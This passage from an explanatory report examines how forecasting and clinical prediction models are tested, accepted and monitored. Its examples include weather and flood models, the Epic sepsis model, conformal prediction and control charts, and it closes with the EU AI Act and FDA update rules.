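Blurring matters most for extremes, which are also the events people most need to be warned about. Lee (2026), in *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나* (on whether learned weather models have overtaken supercomputers), reports two contrasting results. In a 2023 paper by its developers, GraphCast beat ECMWF's high-resolution physics forecast, HRES, on more than 90% of 1,380 measures. In a *Science Advances* paper of May 2026, HRES consistently beat GraphCast and two other learned models, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, on record-breaking heat, cold and wind.

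Both results can be true because records are so rare that a model could do worse on every one of them and still do better on nearly all of the 1,380 averages. Learned models have particular difficulty with records because, by definition, their training data for that place contain nothing as extreme, whereas physics-based models don't depend on such examples. The Gulf Coast snow shows that a learned model can sometimes forecast an event well without a close precedent, but one success chosen by its developers is much weaker evidence than a systematic test.

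The result has two limits. First, an evaluator also has to count false alarms (here, predicted records that never came), as with the glucose test limited to real lows. Second, the three learned models that Lee names date from 2022 and 2023. They are trained to minimise an average error and give a single forecast, unlike several newer models.

### Training a model to give a range

AIFS ENS learns from a version of the continuous ranked probability score, one of the proper scoring rules. For an ensemble of forecasts *x* and an outcome *y*, the score at one point on the map is

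$$\text{CRPS} = \text{mean}\,|x_i - y| \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{mean}\,|x_i - x_j|$$

and lower is better. The first term is the average error of the ensemble's members. The second is half the average difference between pairs of members, so the score improves if they disagree where the weather is uncertain.

In the example with four squares, an ensemble in which every member forecasts 5 m/s in every square has an average score of 7.5 per square. If each member instead forecasts a full storm in a square chosen at random, the average error is still 7.5, but the members also differ from each other by 7.5 on average, which lowers the score to 3.75. The network now scores best by forecasting realistic storms in different places.

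A score calculated at single points wouldn't register that a member had storms in two squares at once. In version 2, ECMWF changed to a loss that works at several spatial scales. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* rates the ensemble's fine detail as significantly better than AIFS Single's, though its clouds are still coarse. The ensemble's members also differ too much. From day two to day eight, their spread in temperature about 1.5 km up is larger than the actual error, so the forecast makes the weather look less certain than it is. That is safer than overconfidence, but it would lead users with a low risk threshold to act too often.

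The clearest progress on cyclone intensity comes from Google's WeatherNext Cyclones, a model built to forecast cyclones. Google trained it on past cyclones as well as global weather, and it produces large ensembles of forecasts up to 15 days ahead. Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts* reproduces the developers' summary of a test on storms from 2023 to 2025. On average, the model predicted track, intensity and the extent of strong winds as well as the leading operational models did in forecasts made a day or more later. So earlier learned models forecast cyclones that were too weak because of how developers trained them, and other learned models don't have to share the fault.

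### Withholding the highest flood

Flood forecasters can test for unprecedented events more directly, by leaving the worst flood out of the model's training data. *Flood forecasting with machine learning models in an operational framework* (Nevo, Morin and colleagues, 2021) reports such a test of Google's warning system in India and Bangladesh. The system predicted water levels at river gauges up to 48 hours ahead. When a predicted level passed a warning threshold, a second model mapped which land would flood.

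A river-level forecast's score depends heavily on the baseline. Hydrologists use R², which they call the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, to compare a forecast's errors with those of always predicting the average level. The network Google used had a median score of 0.99 across 167 gauges, out of a maximum of 1. But large rivers change slowly, so the last reading is already a good forecast. When Nevo and colleagues used the last reading as the baseline instead of the average, the median fell to 0.67. At the worst gauge the score was −0.61, which means the network did worse there than a forecast of no change.

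The flood maps were evaluated with a "leave-extreme-out" test in 126 areas. In each area, the model trained without the highest flood or any flood within 30 cm of it, and then mapped the highest one. Removing the similar floods is important because a model that has seen a flood 5 cm lower hardly has to extrapolate.

Two flood-mapping models were tested. The thresholding model learns, for each small square of land, the river level at which that square floods. For a river level above the record, it expands the largest known flood outwards. The manifold model also uses the height of the land. For such a level, it raises the highest known water surface by the amount the river at the gauge exceeds its record. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of predicted flooding that was real with the share of real flooding that the map included.

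| | One year withheld: median | Range | Highest flood withheld: median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholding | 69 | 42–92 | 77 | 2–97 |
| Manifold | 69 | 37–91 | 76 | 10–95 |

The median scores are higher for the extreme floods, perhaps because a very large flood fills the whole valley floor and is easier to map. But the worst scores are much lower, and in at least one area the thresholding map of the highest flood was almost entirely wrong. Some of the wider range is due to chance, because each area's score in this test comes from one flood, while in the other test it is the median of several years. Even so, people in the badly mapped area would have had only that map.

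Nevo and colleagues judged the scores high enough for operational use without stating a minimum, but Google was selective in practice. At 143 of the 376 gauges, it couldn't get a good enough flood map and sent alerts without one. It also dropped its physics-based flood model after the thresholding model did better in nine of 11 areas. The leave-extreme-out test covered only the maps, so it didn't test whether the network could predict a record river level.

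### Global flood models and false alarms

Google has since built a global flood model, which ECMWF used as the benchmark for its own learned model, AIFL (Artificial Intelligence for Floods). *AIFL* (2026) reports that ECMWF's model matched or beat Google's at 43% of more than 1,200 shared river stations. ECMWF describes AIFL as a possible complement to its physics-based flood systems.

A flood model trained on reconstructed past weather may do much worse when it runs on real weather forecasts. The same problem affected the neural networks for Texas tide gauges, which were given measured wind in a test of forecasts. To deal with it, ECMWF trained its flood model, AIFL, on 40 years of reconstructed weather and then on actual forecasts from 2016 to 2019. It tested the model on 2021 to 2024, in 2,000 river basins.

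The median Kling–Gupta efficiency, which combines correlation, bias and variability into a score where 1 is perfect, was 0.66. ECMWF notes that this is above the level hydrologists usually consider satisfactory. That level, like a minimum R², is not based on any decision about a flood.

AIFL gave no false alarms for floods up to the 50-year level, but it missed some floods, especially the rarest. Over four years, 2,000 basins should have about 160 50-year floods. If AIFL had warned of only 30 of them, all correctly, the true share of false alarms among its warnings could still be nearly 10%. Under the cost-loss rule, a town that can evacuate cheaply would be better served by a model that warns more often and is sometimes wrong.

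### Ten centimetres in Goslar

In July 2017, two small rivers flooded the German town of Goslar with about 20 minutes' warning. In *A Spatiotemporal Radar-Based Precipitation Model for Water Level Prediction and Flood Forecasting*, Dhankhar, Wittek and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the river level there from radar images of rain. They used the 2017 flood only for testing, so the training data contained nothing like it.

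Besides the usual averages, they counted how often forecasts were within 10 cm of the true level, using only times when the water was above 40 cm and rising or steady. Of the more than 205,000 quarter-hours in the test, 267 met these conditions. The table compares forecasts two hours ahead from the radar network, from an earlier network that uses river sensors, and from a baseline that assumes no change.

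| | No change | Sensor network | Radar network |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE, all times | 0.85 cm | 1.10 cm | 0.85 cm |
| Within 10 cm, high water | 80% | 85% | 83% |
| More than 10 cm too low, high water | 15% | 9% | 12% |
| Average error outside 10 cm | 23 cm | 28 cm | 23 cm |
| Largest error | 64 cm | 84 cm | 61 cm |

The radar network had an RMSE below 1 cm, but it was off by more than 10 cm in about one in six of the cases that matter, and once by 61 cm. The river level is nearly constant almost all the time, so the average error is a poor guide to how the network performs in floods.

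The sensor network has the worst RMSE but the largest share of forecasts within 10 cm. A developer who ranked by RMSE would reject it in favour of a baseline that never predicts a rise. But its misses are also the largest, so a gross-error limit might still rule it out. The comparison is slightly uneven because the sensor network's results cover 297 high-water cases instead of 267.

At longer lead times, the gap between R² and the tolerance becomes very wide.

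| Hours ahead | R², radar network | Within 10 cm, radar network | Within 10 cm, no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 83% | 80% |
| 4 | 0.96 | 69% | 64% |
| 8 | 0.93 | 51% | 43% |
| 12 | 0.90 | 37% | 31% |

Twelve hours ahead, the radar network still has an R² of 0.90, but 52% of its high-water forecasts are more than 10 cm too low. Dhankhar and colleagues argue that it can at least predict that the water will rise, which gives the authorities time to prepare. That may be enough to call in staff but not to decide which streets to evacuate.

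Even these figures may slightly overstate accuracy. The researchers smoothed the river levels with a two-hour moving average, which lowers sharp peaks. The 267 cases also cover less than three days of high water in almost six years. The radar network adds its predicted change to the latest gauge reading, so it would have no starting point if the flood knocked out the gauge.

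## Conditions of use, monitoring and legal duties after acceptance

The Goslar network's results all come from a working gauge, so they don't show how well the network would predict a flood that knocks the gauge out. Every acceptance applies only to the conditions of its test, and those can change once the predictor is in service. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every medical prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated, because patients, treatments and measuring methods keep changing.

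### Conditions of use and declined cases

The conditions of use are the inputs and circumstances that an acceptance covers. Some are easy to state and check, such as a requirement that the gauge be working, or the Texas researchers' rule against using their networks during a hurricane. Others are harder to check, because a case can have every input within the training range and still combine them in an unfamiliar way, as some of the fuel-bundle cases did.

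A predictor can also estimate how doubtful each case is and decline to predict the most doubtful ones, which is called abstention. Suppose a port tests a forecast on 1,000 independent cases and allows at most 10% of the errors to exceed 15 cm. The forecast fails because 120 errors exceed that tolerance. But 60 of those errors are in the 100 cases that the model rated most doubtful, and another 46 are in the next 200. The table shows the effect of withholding the doubtful forecasts. Coverage is the share of cases that still get a forecast.

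| Forecasts withheld | Coverage | Outside tolerance, of those issued | Accurate forecasts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.0% | 0 |
| Most doubtful 100 | 90% | 6.7% | 40 |
| Most doubtful 300 | 70% | 2.0% | 194 |

The model passes with 10% of its forecasts withheld. A developer could get almost any model to pass by withholding forecasts until the rest were good enough, so the criterion also needs a minimum coverage. The minimum should apply separately to the conditions that matter most, because if most of the withheld forecasts fall during cold fronts, the port loses forecasts when ships need them.

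The port also has to count what happens in the declined cases, because captains will use something else. If they use the tide table and its predictions are outside the tolerance in 70 of the 100 declined cases, the port gets 130 bad predictions out of 1,000, more than if the model had never declined. Declining helps only if it leads people to do something safer, such as waiting or leaving a wider margin.

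### Conformal prediction

A model's own estimate of its uncertainty may be wrong, as the runway network's was. Conformal prediction corrects for this by using the model's errors on cases it hasn't seen. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Train the model on one part of the data.
2. Run it on *n* other cases, called the calibration set, and record the size of each error.
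3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest. For a range that should contain the true value with probability 1 − α, take the error in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and call it *q*.
4. Turn each new prediction into a range that extends *q* on either side.

With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the margin is the 90th smallest error, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that error is 12 cm, a forecast of 50 cm becomes a range from 38 to 62 cm.

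This works because, if the new case comes from the same conditions as the 99 calibration cases, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds even if the errors aren't Gaussian or the model is bad, though a bad model gets a wide range.

However, the 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the port might have drawn. With 99 cases, the true figure for any one set could easily be 87% or 93%. To be 95% confident of at least 90%, the port would have to use the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th.

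The 90% is also an average over all kinds of weather. If cold fronts make up 10% of hours, the range could contain the true level in only 40% of those hours and 95.6% of the others, and the overall rate would still be 90%. Calibrating separately on cold fronts would solve this, but a 99% range, which the tanker captain with a 1% threshold would want, needs at least 99 calibration cases. At four strong fronts a winter, collecting 99 independent cases would take about 25 years.

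There is no guarantee after conditions shift. Suppose the errors are Gaussian and the model completely misses a 15 cm rise in water level caused by an ocean eddy. The range of 12 cm either way would then contain the true level only about 34% of the time.

### Comparing the range with the tolerance

The four steps give every forecast a range of the same width, so a port that compared the width with its tolerance would have to accept all the forecasts or none. To get a width that varies, the developer divides each calibration error by the model's uncertainty estimate for that case, *s*, and finds *q* from these ratios. The range for a new case then extends *q* × *s* on either side, and the port issues the forecast only if

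$$q \times s \le \text{tolerance}$$

If *q* is 1.8 and the model's estimate on a calm day is 4 cm, the range extends 7.2 cm and the port issues the forecast. If the estimate is 14 cm on the day of a cold front, the range extends 25 cm and the port withholds the forecast.

Even if at least 90% of all forecasts are within tolerance, the share may be lower among those the port issues. If the port issues 70% of its forecasts and all the misses are among them, up to 10/70, or 14%, of the issued forecasts could be outside tolerance. The port therefore still has to test the issued forecasts as a group.

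The rule can also show that a predictor is of little use. A 90% range for the cuffless blood pressure estimates from daily life would extend nearly 30 mmHg above and below each estimate. With a tolerance of 10 mmHg, the device would have to withhold almost every reading.

### A control chart for errors outside tolerance

Monitoring can detect a shift after it has happened. A control chart, which comes from factory quality control, plots a count over time and marks a limit that the count would rarely exceed by chance alone.

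Suppose a hospital accepts a blood pressure monitor with 5% of its errors beyond 15 mmHg, the most that British grade A allows. Each month, staff check it against a cuff on 100 different patients. They expect five errors outside the tolerance, and they set the limit three SDs higher:

$$100 \times 0.05 + 3\sqrt{100 \times 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 5 + 6.5 = 11.5$$

A month with 12 or more errors outside the tolerance is therefore a signal to investigate. If the monitor hasn't changed, this will happen by chance about once in 20 years. If the true share has doubled to 10%, each month has a 30% chance of reaching 12, so the hospital will wait 3.4 months on average for a signal. If the share has tripled to 15%, the chance is 84% and the signal will usually come in the first month.

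A cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) is better at detecting small, lasting changes. Each month, staff subtract a chosen value, such as 7, from the count and add the result to a running total, which they reset to zero if it becomes negative. For monthly counts of 4, 6, 9, 8, 10 and 9, the totals are 0, 0, 2, 3, 6 and 8. With an alarm level of 8, the chart signals in the sixth month, although no monthly count reached 12. A lower alarm level would give earlier signals but more false alarms.

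Both charts assume that cases are independent. A port that charted every hourly forecast would get false alarms several times a year, because one bad storm can put dozens of consecutive hours outside the tolerance.

The charts also depend on reference values, which can arrive late. If the cuff readings took two months to reach whoever draws the chart, the average wait for a signal of doubled errors would grow from 3.4 months to 5.4. For a map of extreme floods, the next reference value may be decades away. In the meantime, staff can check whether the inputs have changed and whether the predictor is declining more cases. This is quick, but it won't reveal a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome, such as one caused by a new medicine that alters a patient's pulse and pressure in different ways.

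### When a good prediction prevents its own outcome

A medical warning, unlike a tide forecast, is meant to change the outcome it predicts. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) explains why this makes a successful model look worse. In the following example, 100 of 1,000 patients would fall ill without treatment, and a model raises alerts for 200 patients, including 80 of those 100.

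| | Nobody acts on the alerts | Doctors prevent half the illness among alerted patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who fall ill | 100 | 60 |
| Share of them with an alert | 80% | 67% |
| Share of alerts followed by illness | 40% | 20% |
| Share of patients without an alert who stay well | 97.5% | 97.5% |

Both columns describe the same model. A hospital that compared the figures from before and after installation might conclude that the model had deteriorated and switch it off, even though it was preventing 40 illnesses.

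Ansari and colleagues correct for this by estimating how much the model has changed the illness rate. Here the rate has fallen from 10% to 6%, a change of −4 percentage points, and 20% of patients get an alert. The true share of alerts that would be followed by illness is the observed share minus the change divided by the alert rate:

$$0.20 - \frac{-0.04}{0.20} = 0.40$$

In their simulations, this method's estimates came close to the true figures. In practice, the −4 points is hard to know, because the hospital has to estimate how well the treatment works from records in which doctors chose whom to treat, and it can't test whether the treated patients differed from the others in ways that nobody recorded. The method also handles only yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient.

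A more direct solution is to hide the predictions for a random sample of patients and measure the model's accuracy on them. This would give an unbiased estimate, but it could harm those patients if the model works. Tracking whether patients' health improves avoids this risk, but the result also depends on whether doctors trust the alerts and on anything else that changes in the hospital.

If a model predicts that certain patients will die whatever anyone does, doctors may stop treating them, and the deaths will then confirm the prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that such a model can go on ranking patients well while it harms them. Steady accuracy after release is therefore much weaker evidence of fitness for a model that guides treatment than for a tide forecast, which cannot affect the tide.

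### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's sepsis risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals installed it. Many hospitals adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, not much better than guessing. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%), yet it raised alerts for 18% of all patients, or about seven false alarms for each case it found. Only 183 of the cases it found were patients who hadn't received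 antibiotics in time, the group an alert could have helped most.

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap mainly to the reference values. Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. So the model had learned to predict sepsis that doctors had recognised, at about the time they recognised it. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the federal government's and ignored scores from after a doctor had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides disagreed about the definition. But a warning is useful to a hospital only if it comes before the doctor has recognised the sepsis.

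The paper on self-fulfilling prophecies suggests that the model may have looked bad because doctors were acting on its alerts, but this seems unlikely to explain much of the result. For the model's true detection rate to be 60% instead of 33%, doctors would have had to prevent about 1,700 cases of sepsis after an alert, twice as many as the alerts were found to have caught.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can retrain on its own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it performed better than the original at every site.

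The results at a working threshold were less impressive. Wong and colleagues set the alert level at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. That level ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, on a scale of 0 to 100, so a hospital can't safely copy another's threshold. Between 13% and 26% of the patients with an alert had sepsis, depending on the site.

The 60% also leaves out declined cases. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count yet. At Michigan, these patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases. If they count as misses, the model caught 0.60 × 0.699, or 42%, of cases there. No model could have given much warning for patients who were septic almost on arrival, but a hospital that expects to catch 60% of its cases should know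 that the figure excludes them.

Wong and colleagues studied the model after the hospitals started using it, which could also have inflated its measured accuracy. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis. The rate of sepsis didn't rise after installation, so the effect was probably small.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, avoided this problem by testing the second version at three Boston-area hospitals while doctors couldn't see its scores. They analysed the same 31,951 stays in two ways. The AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, taken from the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it and from the whole stay for the others. It fell to 0.62 when they judged the scores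 hour by hour, according to whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

The number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. Staff have to respond to alerts as they come, so the hourly analysis is closer to their experience. These hospitals hadn't retrained the model on their own records, and retraining might have improved the results. In the four health systems that had retrained it, the AUC for individual predictions over the next 12 hours was between 0.75 and 0.85. Even there, staff would have had to check 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis within those 12 hours. Neither study measured whether the model saves lives.

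### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets testing duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as remote biometric identification, and others because they are part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device. Article 9(8), reproduced in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, requires the provider to test a system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. A requirement, set before testing, that no more than 10% of errors exceed 15 cm would be such a threshold.

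However, the law doesn't require such a threshold. The main accuracy duty in the European Commission's *Article 15* is to reach an "appropriate" level and maintain it throughout the system's life. Providers must declare the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. They must also deal with feedback loops in systems that keep learning in service, where biased outputs can affect later inputs. The article doesn't specify a metric, so a provider might declare only an AUC or an MAE.

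According to the European Commission's *Recital 74*, the appropriate level of accuracy depends on both the intended purpose and the state of the art. These two criteria can conflict, as they did for laboratory tests. The recital doesn't settle whether a provider may sell the best available model if it isn't accurate enough for its purpose.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems classed by use and 2 August 2028 for those classed by product. A system on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged. A medical predictor released in July 2028 and never redesigned could therefore be exempt from the testing duty if no public authority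 used it. Aviation is largely outside these provisions, but its regulators will take the Act's requirements into account in their own rules.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) listed a published standard for quality management under the Act, but those for risk management and for testing computer vision were still in development. The accuracy standard is at an even earlier stage. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from the German standards body DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the project's start date.

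The standards are unlikely to supply the missing numbers. CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It also defines a system's intended purpose to include the conditions of use stated by the provider. The provider therefore decides how accurate the system must be and under what conditions.

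### Updates to medical devices in the United States

Retraining a model can improve it overall but make it worse for some patients, so accepting one version doesn't automatically mean accepting the next. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review for a significant change. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes an alternative for AI-enabled medical devices. The manufacturer submits a plan with its original application, listing the updates it expects to make and explaining how it will test them.

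Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned updates without another submission. If an update isn't in the plan or fails the plan's acceptance criteria, the manufacturer has to apply again. The guidance isn't binding, but an authorised plan becomes part of the device's description, and the manufacturer must follow it exactly.

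If the update plan for a blood pressure monitor allows each version's share of errors outside tolerance to be up to one percentage point higher than the previous version's, ten updates could raise the share from 5% to 15%. It would be safer to compare every version with the original limit and to test each one on new patients, because a manufacturer that keeps testing on the same people will gradually fit the model to them.

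### Who sets the numbers

Under the AI Act, the provider chooses the thresholds, and for some systems an outside body checks that choice before release. Under a change control plan, the manufacturer proposes the thresholds and the FDA decides whether to authorise them. For glucose monitors, the FDA set the required shares itself and wrote them into the rule.

The AI Act covers systems as different as face recognition and heart monitors, which is a good reason for a general law not to set numerical thresholds. But providers benefit from thresholds that their own products can meet, and an outside assessor may find it hard to object without a figure to compare them with.

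Buyers can set their own requirements. In a silent test on its own patients, a hospital could require a sepsis model to raise no more than ten false alerts for each true one and to give at least two hours' warning in half of all cases. The version that Tuttle and colleagues tested would have failed both requirements, because it raised 24 false alerts for each true one and gave two hours' warning in only about 31% of cases.
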